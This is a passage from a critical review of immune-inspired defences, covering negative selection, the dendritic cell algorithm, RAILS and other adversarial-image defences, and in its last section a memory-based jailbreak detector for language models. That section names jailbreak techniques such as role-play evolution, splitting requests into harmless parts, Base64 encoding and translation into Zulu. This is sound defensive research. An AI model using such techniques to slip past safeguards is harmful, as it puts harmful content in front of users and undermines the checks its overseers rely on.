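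The table's other rows overstate how well the best methods performed. Stibor and colleagues tested each method on the same normal records it had learned from, so all the false-alarm rates are too low. Positive selection stores every one of those records, so its rate is automatically zero. The mix of attacks was also uneven. Nearly 99 per cent were denial-of-service floods, which overwhelm a system with traffic. Each sample contained only about 11 attempts at unauthorised access from a remote machine, so a method could miss them all and still score above 99.9 per cent. V-detector did poorly even on this test because it missed the floods.

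A companion study, Stibor, Mohr and colleagues' *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (2005), found a more basic problem. To reach high accuracy, both negative and positive selection needed examples of anomalies as well as normal data, whereas the one-class SVM needed only normal data. The appeal of the immune approach was supposed to be that it didn't need examples of attacks. One likely reason it needed them is that someone has to choose the size of the safety margin, which is hard to do well without seeing data that falls outside it.

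Ji and Dasgupta replied that most of the reported problems came from misapplying the technique or were not specific to negative selection. They also argued that positive selection is unrealistic when there are many normal examples, because it has to compare each new point with all of them. Stibor and Timmis, in *Comments on Real-Valued Negative Selection vs. Real-Valued Positive Selection and One-Class SVM*, tested both claims on 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. They used Ji's own program, two versions of his algorithm and his improved estimate of coverage. The program never finished, even when they cut the normal data to 60 pictures of the digit nine.

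They then reduced the data for positive selection to a tenth, either by random sampling or by clustering, which replaces each group of similar pictures with one average picture. In one set of runs, positive selection caught 83.4 per cent of the wrong digits with 10.1 per cent false alarms, while the one-class SVM caught 75.9 per cent with 11.0 per cent false alarms. So positive selection could work with fewer examples, but it was still slow. One run for one digit took about two hours, while the SVM finished every digit at every setting in under five minutes.

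Stibor and Timmis point out that positive selection, the successful method in that test, is a nearest-neighbour classifier with a distance limit, despite its immune-sounding name. Researchers had used spheres around stored examples since the 1960s.

### Danger signals and straight lines

In *An Immune-Inspired Approach to Anomaly Detection*, Twycross and Aickelin (2009) accept that early immune-inspired systems for computer security had only limited success, and suggest that the designers had taken too simple a view of the immune system. They favour a second generation with several types of artificial cell, each processing information differently. The main example is the dendritic cell algorithm, which its developers applied to port scans (probes for open connections) and botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

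The algorithm keeps a population of artificial cells. Each one collects danger signals, such as a burst of error messages, and safe signals, such as a steady rate of traffic, and notes which programs were active at the time. When it has collected enough, it gives a verdict. In a simplified version, with D for the total danger signal and S for the total safe signal, the verdict is "danger" if

D − 2S > 0

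A cell with D = 9 and S = 2 scores 5 and reports danger, while one with D = 3 and S = 4 scores −5 and reports safety. A program's anomaly score is the fraction of cells exposed to it that reported danger. If seven out of ten did, the program scores 0.7.

This rule is a linear classifier with fixed weights. Stibor, Oates and colleagues (2009), in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, show that the signal-processing part of the full algorithm is a collection of linear classifiers with parallel boundaries. For example, two cells might draw the lines D − 2S = 0 and D − 2S = 4, and more cells would add more parallel lines. If normal activity produces moderate amounts of both signals, and attacks can push either signal up or down, no set of parallel lines separates attacks from normal activity. Stibor and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is of very limited use on more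 complex problems.

This result applies only to how the algorithm combines signals. The algorithm also links those signals to the programs active at the time, which an ordinary linear classifier does not do, and averaging the outputs of many cells can smooth out brief disturbances. But the designer has to choose beforehand which measurements indicate danger, so the algorithm still relies on knowledge of past attacks. The designer also has to set the weight of each measurement, which a standard linear classifier would learn from data.

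The developers took the criticism seriously enough to test a replacement for the algorithm's classification stage. *Quiet in class* (2011), by Gu, Feyereisl and colleagues, including the algorithm's inventor, Julie Greensmith, describes that stage as known to be flawed and replaces it with a conventional machine-learning method.

### Detectors without the search

Textor's *Negative Selection Algorithms* describes the strongest answer to Kim and Bentley's scaling problem. He and his colleagues wrote a program that builds a compressed structure representing every surviving detector at once, so it doesn't have to make them one at a time. For some types of detector, including the adjacent-match and chunk rules, this takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The program then counts how many detectors match a new string and uses the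 count as an anomaly score. The user can trade missed anomalies against false alarms by moving the score's threshold.

A chunk detector survives if its digits never occur at its position in the normal data. The number of chunk detectors that match a new string is therefore the number of three-digit windows in that string that no normal string has in the same place. For 1000, the first window, 100, is new, but the second, 000, occurs there in the normal data, so the score is 1. The program can compute this score without making any detectors, by storing the normal windows and checking each window of the new string against them.

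This avoids generating detectors one by one, but the holes remain. With the original rule and all 12 surviving detectors, every string the detectors can catch scores 3, while 1000 and 1001 score zero, the same as the normal data. Textor also warns that counting adjacent-match detectors can still be too slow for big files and large alphabets. He suggests a simpler score, the length of the longest match with any surviving detector, which he says often classifies about as well. Faster generation also doesn't address Kim and Bentley's objection that adjacent fields are the wrong thing to compare.

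The shortcut also makes negative selection look less distinctive. With it, the program stores normal windows and looks for unfamiliar ones, so it gives the same answers as a method not inspired by the immune system.

### Is there an advantage over ordinary one-class methods?

Garrett's 2005 survey assessed whether each type of artificial immune system was distinctive and effective. He concluded that all the types largely met these criteria for usefulness, but only two met both with any certainty. The most favourable evidence since then comes from proponents. *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the Last Decade* (Gupta and Dasgupta, 2021) compared V-detector with ten ordinary methods on 17 public datasets. The scores appear to give the chance that a method ranks a random anomaly above a random normal example, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

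| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.818 |
| V-detector, recalculated | 0.816 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.808 |
| One-class SVM | 0.793 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.776 |
| V-detector, as published | 0.77 |

The published average for V-detector doesn't match the 17 scores it is based on. Those scores average 0.816, which would move V-detector from the middle of the ranking to nearly level with isolation forest, a method that measures how few random cuts separate a point from the rest. V-detector had the outright best score on six datasets. On another, a set of diabetes records, it scored 0.4, which is worse than guessing and well below every other method.

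The comparison still doesn't establish an advantage, because V-detector received different data. Gupta and Dasgupta first reduced each dataset to two dimensions with t-SNE, which maps similar records close together. This avoids the problem with high-dimensional spheres. But standard t-SNE maps a whole dataset at once and can't add new records afterwards, so the test records would have influenced the map. A detector monitoring live traffic couldn't use this method, because the records it has to check aren't available in advance. A fair test would give the other ten methods the same maps, or give V-detector data reduced by a method that also works on new records.

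Gupta and Dasgupta also created two-dimensional shapes to show where negative selection should do well. One was a ring, with anomalies both outside it and in the hole at its centre. V-detector made virtually no errors on the ring, while the one-class SVM got 13.5 per cent wrong and nearest neighbours got 2.5 per cent wrong. On a solid pentagon, V-detector got 9 per cent wrong, about as many as the SVM, and nearest neighbours got 0.9 per cent wrong. The ordinary methods ran at their default settings. The ring result is a small success for negative selection and supports the claim that spheres can find pockets of anomalies inside normal data, although nearest neighbours can find most of them too.

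The newest evaluation, Widuliński and Wawryn's *An evaluation of an artificial immune system based approach to anomaly detection* (2026), covers the task for which Forrest and colleagues designed negative selection, detecting changes in programs. Widuliński and Wawryn add a second set of detectors, which they call intercellular receptors. A detector that checks program code one short string at a time could miss an infection that puts familiar strings in an unfamiliar order. The name suggests that the new receptors span the joins between strings, which could allow them to detect such a change. They measured detection rate, memory use and speed, and report that their version matched or outperformed existing methods, with an average improvement of 8.1 per cent in detection accuracy.

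An average gain of that size is worth following up, but it doesn't establish an advantage over one-class methods. The gain means little without the false-alarm rate on the same programs. Beating an older form of negative selection would show that the receptors help, while beating a well-tuned one-class SVM or nearest-neighbour method would show that the immune approach itself helps.

Widuliński's 2023 overview cites work by González, Dasgupta and Kozma, who observed that generalising from normal data matters less when the defender knows all of it, as she does when checking that program files haven't changed. But in that case she can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that will almost certainly differ if even one bit of the file does. A hash is an even stronger alternative to negative selection here, with no holes that an attacker can practically use. To be worth using,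 negative selection would have to work on programs that change legitimately, where a hash would raise an alarm at every update.

Its proponents can also point to benefits other than accuracy, such as being able to put different detectors on different computers. Suppose each of ten machines has a 40 per cent chance of catching any attack that detectors can catch at all, independently of the others. Such an attack, if it reaches all ten, escapes with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. Ten copies of one SVM would all give the same answer, though a defender could train ten different SVMs on random parts of the data. Either approach also increases false alarms. If each machine wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal inputs, independently of the others, the ten together will flag 9.6 per cent.

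The other possible benefit is privacy. A set of detectors describes what normal data don't look like, so a defender might share the detectors without sharing the data. Clever Algorithms credits Fernando Esponda with showing that negative representations have some privacy advantages, and Gupta and Dasgupta list password and authentication systems that use the idea.

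## Do immune-inspired defences protect image classifiers?

Adversarial examples are hard for anomaly detectors to catch because they look almost exactly like normal images. Three research teams have nevertheless tried immune-inspired methods on attacked images. One method uses mutated training images to correct the classifier's answer, another flags suspicious-looking images, and the third filters the attacker's changes out of face photographs.

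### RAILS, step by step

*RAILS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the Robust Adversarial Immune-inspired Learning System, a defence from the University of Michigan modelled on the way B cells multiply and mutate until they bind to a germ. It builds on deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), an earlier defence that runs an image through a neural network and finds the training images that produce the most similar values in the network's hidden layers. DkNN then uses the labels of those neighbours to classify the image. An attacker can beat DkNN by altering an image so that most of its neighbours belong to the wrong class.

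RAILS classifies an image in four steps:

1. **Sensing.** It compares the network's answer with the labels of the image's neighbours. If they agree well enough, it accepts the network's answer and stops.
2. **Flocking.** It finds the nearest training images in each class separately. With ten neighbours per class, an attacked picture of a cat starts with ten cats, ten dogs and ten of everything else, so the true class always has candidates.
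3. **Affinity maturation.** It copies these neighbours with small random changes, then breeds new candidates from them. Both parents of a candidate come from the same class, and the candidate inherits their label. On CIFAR-10 this goes on for ten generations.
4. **Consensus.** The 5 per cent of candidates closest to the image vote on its label. With 100 candidates in each of ten classes, that makes 50 voters.

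Closeness, or affinity, is the distance between two images' hidden-layer values f, with a minus sign:

A(x₁, x₂) = −‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖

RAILS picks parents with a probability proportional to e^(A/τ), where A is the negative of a candidate's distance and τ controls how strongly RAILS favours close candidates. If τ is 1, a candidate at distance 1 is e^(−1)/e^(−2) ≈ 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as one at distance 2.

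Each new candidate takes each of its values at random from one of its two parents. The published formula takes a value from the first parent with probability A₁/(A₁ + A₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the parents' affinities. Because affinities are negative, the formula wrongly favours the more distant parent. If the parents lie at distances 1 and 3, the closer one supplies on average only −1/(−1 − 3), or a quarter, of the values. This may be an error in the paper that isn't in the program.

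Every class has the same opportunity to evolve towards the image, so breeding helps only if candidates from the true class end up closest. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that they do, reasoning that a small attack leaves an image near its true class. They illustrate this with two pictures of birds, neither of them attacked, that DkNN got wrong and RAILS got right. Over the generations, bird candidates came to dominate the group closest to each picture.

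The team also ran a biological experiment. They immunised mice with a protein from egg white, then exposed the animals' B cells to the same protein or a different one and used fluorescence to estimate how well the cells bound to it. With the familiar protein, the estimated affinity rose, dipped and rose again, and RAILS produced a curve of similar shape. The biological curve is a smooth line drawn through five measurements taken over ten days. Even a perfect match would show only that RAILS behaves like the immune system, which has no bearing on whether an attacker can beat RAILS.

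### The published results

These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255:

| Test | Network alone | DkNN | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.26% | 86.63% | 82% |
| PGD | 32.57% | 41.69% | 52.01% |
| AutoAttack | 30.26% | 41.77% | 52.84% |
| ASK, aimed at the neighbour search | 34.21% | 37.8% | 45.5% |

RAILS did better than DkNN under all eight types of attack that Wang and colleagues tried, including one that pastes a conspicuous patch onto the picture. They describe the loss of clean accuracy as not appreciable, but it is more than five points compared with the network alone. If a share s of images arrives under a PGD attack, the percentages of errors are:

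network alone: 12.74 + 54.69s

RAILS: 18 + 29.99s

On these figures, RAILS makes fewer errors only when s is above 0.21, or about one image in five. For RAILS to make fewer errors than DkNN, s must exceed a threshold of nearly one in three.

The network was also a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues had trained it adversarially, but at a budget of 4/255, half the one they used in the test. The 2018 model by Mądry and colleagues, which was trained at the full budget, scores 44.04 per cent under AutoAttack and 87.14 per cent on clean images. Even if RAILS's own score is sound, its lead shrinks from about 20 points to nine against that model. This comparison is rough because the two networks have different designs. A better one would add RAILS to a network trained at 8/255. Wang and colleagues argue that RAILS can improve any network, including robust ones, but their evidence for CIFAR-10 comes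 from the network trained at 4/255.

The size of the gain also changed between versions of the paper. The first version of *RAILS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reported improvements over DkNN of 5.62, 12.56 and 4.74 points on three datasets. The first two nearly match the later figures for handwritten digits and house numbers, so the third presumably refers to CIFAR-10, where the later version reports a gain of 10.32 points. Since that gain more than doubled, it probably depends a good deal on the set-up.

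### How much does evolution add?

Finding neighbours in every class is ordinary nearest-neighbour classification with a quota. The breeding is what makes RAILS an immune-inspired method. When Wang and colleagues switched it off, robust accuracy fell from 59.2 to 55.65 per cent on 2,000 test images, a difference of 71 images. (These scores are higher than the 52.01 per cent above because the experiment used a single hidden layer. In similar runs, clean accuracy was only about 75 per cent.)

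Other single-layer experiments also suggest that most of the robustness comes from the neighbour search. Going from two neighbours per class to six raised robust accuracy from 53.5 to 59.6 per cent. With ten neighbours per class, increasing the number of candidates fivefold barely changed it (59.5 per cent compared with 60.4). Combining two parents gave 59.8 per cent, against 55.8 for mutation alone, in the largest of three tests. The evolutionary step therefore appears to help, but less than increasing the number of neighbours.

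RAILS can also imitate immune memory by storing candidates that were moderately close to past inputs and adding them to the training data. Wang and colleagues stored 3,000 of these after showing the system some handwritten digits, and DkNN's accuracy on 1,000 newly attacked digits rose from 68.3 to 70.6 per cent. The comparison doesn't include a DkNN with 3,000 extra ordinary examples, so the gain could come from having more data.

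### Which model did the attacks target?

A proper test of RAILS has to attack the whole system, including the neighbour search and the vote. Wang and colleagues specify the target of only one attack, ASK, which they aimed at the flocking step. Several details suggest that the other attacks targeted only the network.

PGD needs a gradient, but RAILS classifies images by looking up neighbours, breeding candidates at random and counting votes, and none of these steps has a usable gradient. An attacker would have to replace them with smooth approximations, and Wang and colleagues describe no such replacement for PGD. For the single-layer experiments, they describe attacking the images, finding that the network's accuracy has fallen to 32.57 per cent, and then applying RAILS to recover some of it. RAILS therefore seems to have been tested on images prepared against the network.

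The AutoAttack results fit that explanation. AutoAttack should do at least as much damage as plain PGD. It reduced the accuracy of the network alone slightly more than PGD did (to 30.26 per cent, against 32.57), but reduced that of RAILS slightly less (to 52.84 per cent, against 52.01). This might be expected if the images were made to fool the network and then given to RAILS. If this is right, the headline score measures resistance to a transfer attack, which is a much easier test than a direct attack on RAILS.

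The CIFAR-100 results are also odd because even the network alone did better under AutoAttack (25.63 per cent) than under PGD (23.7 per cent). The defence can't explain this difference, so either the AutoAttack run was weaker than it should have been or the two attacks used different images.

The most informative results come from adversarial soft k-nearest neighbour (ASK), an attack that several members of the RAILS team published in 2021. An image's list of nearest neighbours changes in sudden jumps, so it gives a gradient search no usable gradient. ASK instead gives every training image a weight that falls smoothly with distance, so the search can find small changes that bring the wrong class closer. ASK did less damage than PGD to the network alone, but it cut RAILS's accuracy from 52.01 to 45.5 per cent when aimed at two layers. A single-layer version appears to have cut it to 41.2 per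 cent, although the defence may also have been using fewer layers in that test. DkNN's accuracy fell to 37.8 per cent under the two-layer attack and about 34 per cent under the single-layer ones.

RAILS has 45.5 per cent accuracy under attack, about the same as the 2018 adversarially trained model, and its clean accuracy is lower. ASK also targets only the neighbour search. A stronger attacker would run the breeding step several times and look for a change to the image that works on average across the runs. This might not be necessary, since breeding adds only a few percentage points.

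All these figures come from the inventors, and the public funding behind the work doesn't count as an independent test. *Immuno-mimetic Deep Neural Networks (Immuno-Net)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper with the same main results, acknowledges funding from Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA.

### What the sensing step would flag

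Wang and colleagues left out the sensing step in their main results and tested it separately. It scores each image by the mismatch between the network's probabilities F and the shares v of its neighbours in each class:

score = −Σ F_c · ln v_c

Suppose the network assigns a picture a probability of 90 per cent for "cat" and 10 per cent for "dog", and nine of the picture's ten nearest neighbours are cats and one is a dog. The score is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33. With a threshold of 0.4, the picture passes. Suppose instead that an attack raises the network's probability for "dog" to 90 per cent, but seven of the ten neighbours are cats and three are dogs. The score is −0.9 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.7 = 1.12, and RAILS flags the picture.

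With that threshold, the step caught 95 per cent of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 56 per cent of clean images. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, then among 1,000 images it flags on average

0.95 + 0.56 × 999 = 560

and only 0.95/560, or 0.17 per cent, of the flagged images are attacks. As an alarm this would be useless. In RAILS, however, a flagged image goes on to the remaining steps and still gets an answer. The cost of a false alarm is extra computing, which Wang and colleagues put at less than a tenth of a second per image. They report that adding the step left clean accuracy unchanged and lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points. It spares a little under half of clean images the extra work.

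The 95 per cent figure applies to attackers who don't know about the check. An attacker who knows about it can try to change which neighbours the image has, as well as the network's answer. If nine of the ten neighbours are then dogs, the score returns to 0.33, the same as for the unaltered cat image.

### Negative detectors for attacked images

*Using Negative Detectors for Identifying Adversarial Data Manipulation in Machine Learning* (Gupta and Dasgupta, 2021) applied negative selection to attacked images. Gupta and Dasgupta argued that existing defences depend too heavily on knowledge of earlier attacks and of the model's design. Their detectors learn from clean data alone and work with any classifier. Gupta's dissertation, *Robust filtering schemes for machine learning systems to defend Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which Dasgupta supervised, gives the fullest description.

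The system keeps a separate set of detectors for each label. If the classifier labels an image a zero, a small network extracts features suited to recognising zeros. The system checks whether those features fall inside any of the spheres V-detector built in the space that clean zeros leave empty. If they do, it rejects the image; otherwise, it accepts the label and adds the image to its clean data. In the experiments, Gupta started with 1,000 clean images per class and rebuilt the detectors after every 100 new images.

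He compared the detectors with ordinary one-class methods on images that a classifier had labelled as zeros. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

| Attack | Negative detectors | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
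| PGD | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| JSMA | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The negative detectors did much better than the one-class SVM against the three attacks that make smaller or more selective changes, but worse against the two that spread noise over the whole picture. This is the most encouraging result for immune-inspired detection of adversarial examples, though it covers only one digit.

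Photographs were harder. On CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, the detectors scored 0.88 against the one-step attack, 0.73 against PGD and 0.63 against JSMA. Gupta tested each class on 200 clean and 200 attacked images. A detector that flagged every one of them would have a detection rate of 1 and a precision of 0.5, giving

2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67

so the PGD score is barely better than flagging everything, and the JSMA score is worse. Gupta attributes the decline on CIFAR-10 to poor features.

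In a later experiment he used different features, measured how image filters changed each picture, and compared V-detector with 21 other methods. He concludes that it consistently outperformed them for every attack and dataset, but his figures don't support this. Angle-based outlier detection, a standard method that looks at the angles between a point and its neighbours, scored higher in all six comparisons:

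| Images and attack | V-detector | Angle-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, one-step attack | 0.98 | 0.9994 |
| Digits, JSMA | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Digits, Carlini–Wagner | 0.94 | 0.9776 |
| CIFAR-10, one-step attack | 0.99 | 0.9982 |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 0.86 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0.78 | 0.8881 |

V-detector scored 0.88 or 0.89 against the one-step attack on CIFAR-10 in the first experiment and 0.99 in this one. The two experiments used different classes, but such a large increase suggests that the choice of features matters at least as much as the choice of detector.

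### Does a moving detector stop an adaptive attacker?

According to Gupta and Dasgupta, the detectors can protect against adaptive attacks by updating themselves, because an attacker can't target a decision boundary that keeps changing. In his dissertation, Gupta claims that an adaptive attack on his complete system is impossible. He tried to build one with BPDA, a technique that replaces the parts of a defence that have no gradient with smooth approximations, and reports that he couldn't formulate it. His failure to attack his own defence is weak evidence that no such attack exists, and the system's accuracy under an adaptive attack remains unmeasured.

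The complete system combines the negative detectors with image filters that it chooses at random for each input. Gupta reasons that with 40 possible sequences of filters, an attacker has a 1 in 40 chance of guessing the right one, and that this puts a successful attack out of computational reach. But 1 in 40 is a high success rate for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

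1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ = 92 per cent

The attacker may not have to guess the sequence if one change can get past many sequences at once, as happened with random ensembles of networks.

Updating also lets an attacker poison the system gradually, because the system learns from whatever it accepts. For example, if the clean values of a single feature run up to 0.50 and the detectors leave a safety margin of 0.03 uncovered, an input at 0.53 gets through and joins the clean data. The next can be at 0.56, and after ten accepted inputs the system treats 0.80 as normal. A static detector would not be open to this attack.

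Gupta recognises that an attacker's queries could bias the detectors. His remedy is to compare recent inputs with the overall distribution, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistical test, and discard them if they differ too much. This should catch a sudden flood of strange inputs. An attacker who mixed a few borderline images into a lot of ordinary traffic would be harder to spot, and the dissertation's robustness evaluation includes no experiment on this.

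### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detectors for adversarial examples had a poor record before immune-inspired ones were developed. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a paper on bypassing ten detection methods. Wang and colleagues cite it as showing that simple outlier detectors are easy to defeat. This is one reason their defence corrects the classifier's answers instead of only flagging adversarial inputs.

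A mathematical argument that Florian Tramèr published in 2022 helps explain the difficulty. It concerns systems that can either label an image or reject it. Such a system is safe on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either rejects it or gives the correct label. Tramèr shows how to turn this system into a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an image z, the new classifier searches the images within ε/2 of z until it finds one that the original system accepts, then gives z the label that the system gave that image.

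Suppose z is an attacked version of x, no more than ε/2 away. The search always finds an image, because x itself is within range and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from z, so it is at most ε from x, and its label must be correct. The new classifier is therefore correct on every attacked version of x within ε/2.

It follows that if a system were safe on 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 16/255, there would have to be a classifier with 95 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255. The best model on RobustBench reaches 73.71 per cent. The search covers a space of 3,072 dimensions and could take impossibly long, so a fast detector might still exist even if no fast classifier does. But a claim of near-perfect detection against every attack within a budget deserves as much scepticism as a claim to have nearly solved robust classification.

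The argument applies to any detector, including those that use spheres from negative selection. Gupta's high scores don't contradict it, because they measure how often the detectors catch particular attacks, and the argument is about the worst attack the budget allows.

### Antibodies for photographs of faces

*Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that cleans each photograph before passing it to a standard face-recognition network, without rejecting any. The paper calls the attacker's noise the antigen and the cleaning method the antibody.

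The method starts from an old idea, that any photograph of a face is roughly an average face plus a weighted sum of standard patterns, called eigenvectors. An antibody is a choice of patterns to keep. If E is the matrix of chosen patterns, the cleaned image is

x_clean = E Eᵀ(x − x_mean) + x_mean

which discards everything that the chosen patterns can't express. Suppose a face differs from the average by 5 units of pattern 1 and 1 unit of pattern 2, and an attack adds 0.2 units of pattern 1 and 0.6 of pattern 3. An antibody that keeps patterns 1 and 2 removes the 0.6 but leaves the 0.2.

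One neural network summarises the noise in the photograph. The system compares this summary with 128 stored noise patterns (its immune memory), and a second component gives each of 1,500 eigenvectors a probability of joining the antibody. In training, the system draws ten antibodies for each photograph and scores them. An antibody scores well if the recognition network processes the cleaned face much as it does the original, the two images have similar pixels, and the antibody uses few eigenvectors. Training then makes antibodies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

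Ren and colleagues describe this as cloning, mutation and selection, but it is also a standard form of reinforcement learning. The attacked photographs come from one-step attacks on a slowly updated copy of the defence, so the method also includes adversarial training. By the end of training the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and they note that the antibodies no longer mutate. The finished defence is a network that selects a filter for each picture and does not evolve while it runs. RAILS, by contrast, breeds candidates for every image it processes, and the negative detectors have no antibodies. The three defences have little in common beyond their inspiration, so the success or failure of one is poor evidence about the others.

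### Results on faces, and an attacker who knows the filter

A face-recognition system decides whether two photographs show the same person. Its equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where it wrongly rejects matching pairs as often as it wrongly accepts different people. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50 per cent. Ren and colleagues used 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs from a public collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, and limited the noise to 4 per cent of the size of the image:

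| | No attack | One-step attack | DeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.44% | 41.97% | 89.49% | 99.71% |
| PIN (one fixed filter for every face) | 1.95% | 6.15% | 7.86% | 29.77% |
| Immune-inspired defence | 1.01% | 4.46% | 5.01% | 14.19% |

The comparison with PIN matters most, because PIN also filters faces by their eigenvectors but applies the same filter to every face. Choosing the filter for each face halved the error under PGD compared with PIN. On a second collection, MegaFace, the new defence had an error of 18.63 per cent under PGD, compared with 33.37 per cent for PIN.

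The advantage is much smaller in other tests. On a set of faces altered by DFANet, a transfer attack designed for face recognition, the new defence had an error rate of 20.43 per cent and PIN 21.95 per cent. When Ren and colleagues digitally added adversarial stickers to the foreheads of 1,000 people, to make the system mistake them for someone else, the new defence resisted 98.4 per cent of the time and PIN 97.6 per cent. They also ran an attack that uses only the system's decisions and gradually reduces the noise needed to fool it. The noise needed to hide a person's identity from the new defence fell by more than half between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The decision-only attack on RAILS had stopped after at most 500 steps, so RAILS's 70.6 per cent accuracy in that test looks optimistic.

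The DFANet result casts doubt on the PGD result. DFANet produced a much lower error rate than PGD against the undefended system (39.71 per cent compared with 99.71) but a higher one against the defended system (20.43 per cent compared with 14.19). The two tests may have allowed different amounts of noise. Still, a transfer attack such as DFANet shouldn't beat a white-box attack that takes the whole defence into account, so the PGD attack probably targeted only the recognition network.

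Ren and colleagues did go on to run an adaptive test, which neither of the other two teams did for a complete defence. The attacker prepares his noise by passing each photograph through a fixed antibody that keeps all 1,500 patterns. Every antibody the defence can choose is a subset of this one, so he no longer wastes effort on noise that all of them would remove. The defence's error rates rose to:

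- 10.76 per cent under the one-step attack, from 4.46;
- 24.92 per cent under DeepFool, from 5.01;
- 38.68 per cent under PGD, from 14.19.

At an error rate of 38.68 per cent, the system wrongly rejects about 1,160 of the 3,000 matching pairs and wrongly accepts the same number of non-matching ones. Ren and colleagues point out that this is still better than most of the rival defences managed. But the rivals were tested against the ordinary attack, and two of them, PIN and a network with built-in denoising, had lower error rates. Having to get past the filter weakens the attack, since without any defence the adaptive noise produced an error of 54.86 per cent, well below the 99.71 per cent of ordinary PGD.

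A better-informed attacker could probably do more damage. The finished antibodies keep only about 500 of the 1,500 patterns, so noise that survives the full set can still fall in the thousand or so that the defence discards. Because the probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, the attacker could predict which patterns the defence will keep for a given face and put the noise there. The attacker could also try to alter the photograph so that the first network misestimates the noise and selects a bad filter. The test used a fixed antibody, which allows for neither attack, so a fully adaptive attacker should be expected to cause at least 38.68 per cent error.

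## Do immune-inspired guards protect language models?

RAILS classifies an image by comparing its hidden-layer values with those of stored examples, and a defender can do the same with prompts. A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, and prompts with similar meanings tend to produce similar lists. Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, store the hidden states of past jailbreaks and check each new prompt against them. They compare this store to immunological memory, which lets the body respond faster to a germ it has encountered before.

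### From hidden state to verdict

Their Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard (MAAG) works in three stages:

1. **Immune detection.** The guard takes the prompt's hidden state from the layer where stored jailbreaks and stored harmless prompts differ most. It finds the most similar stored states of each kind, averages each group, and gives the prompt the label of the closer average.
2. **Response simulation.** A second language model drafts a response in light of that label. A third reviews the prompt, the draft and the label, and sends the draft back if it is harmful or needlessly cautious.
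3. **Memory update.** The guard files the hidden state with the attacks or with the harmless prompts. New entries wait in a short-term memory that the guard doesn't search, and only new kinds of attack and high-quality examples move to the long-term one.

The guard measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two hidden states. Suppose these had only two dimensions, with the stored harmless prompts pointing on average at 0° and the stored jailbreaks at 90°. A new prompt at 60° gets the label "jailbreak", because

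cos(60° − 90°) = 0.87, and cos(60° − 0°) = 0.50

The first stage is a nearest-neighbour classifier that needs examples of attacks. It has to choose one of the two labels even for a prompt unlike anything in the memory, so it can't flag a prompt just for being unfamiliar, which is what negative selection tries to do. Other teams have built similar guards without the immune analogy. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyMem*, present their two-part memory of attacks as a remedy for a "memory gap" in earlier defences, and Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, use an adaptive memory to detect jailbreaks of models that read both images and text.

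### Where the 98 per cent comes from

Leng and colleagues claim 98 per cent detection accuracy and an F1 score of 96 per cent. They tested the guard on five open models from 2023 and 2024, using six attacks that each disguised the same 850 harmful questions. GCG and PAIR appeared in the self-play tests. AutoDAN evolves role-play prompts, DrAttack splits a request into harmless-looking parts, and the last two encode the question in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) or translate it into Zulu. These are the percentages of attacks detected, with averages calculated from the published results:

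| Protected model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DrAttack | Base64 | Zulu | Average | Llama Guard's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 98 | 95 | 93 | 86 | 95 | 92 | 93.2 | 70.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 94 | 88 | 84 | 91 | 19 | 78.7 | 68.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 91 | 65 | 91.7 | 68.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 99 | 98 | 76 | 65 | 60 | 19 | 69.5 | 44.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 98 | 96 | 78 | 96 | 100 | 32 | 83.3 | 51.8 |

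MAAG averaged 83 per cent overall and 98 per cent only on the GCG attacks. It still did better on average than Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta and the strongest of the five rivals on most of the models. But Llama Guard caught more of the Zulu prompts on three of the five models. Another rival, GradSafe, caught 97 per cent of the GCG attacks on Llama 2 and none on the two Vicuna models. Leng and colleagues kept GradSafe's original settings, so retuning might have narrowed the gap.

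The F1 scores add no information, because they fit a test that contained only attacks. Without harmless prompts there can be no false alarms, so precision is 1 and F1 depends only on the detection rate a:

F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

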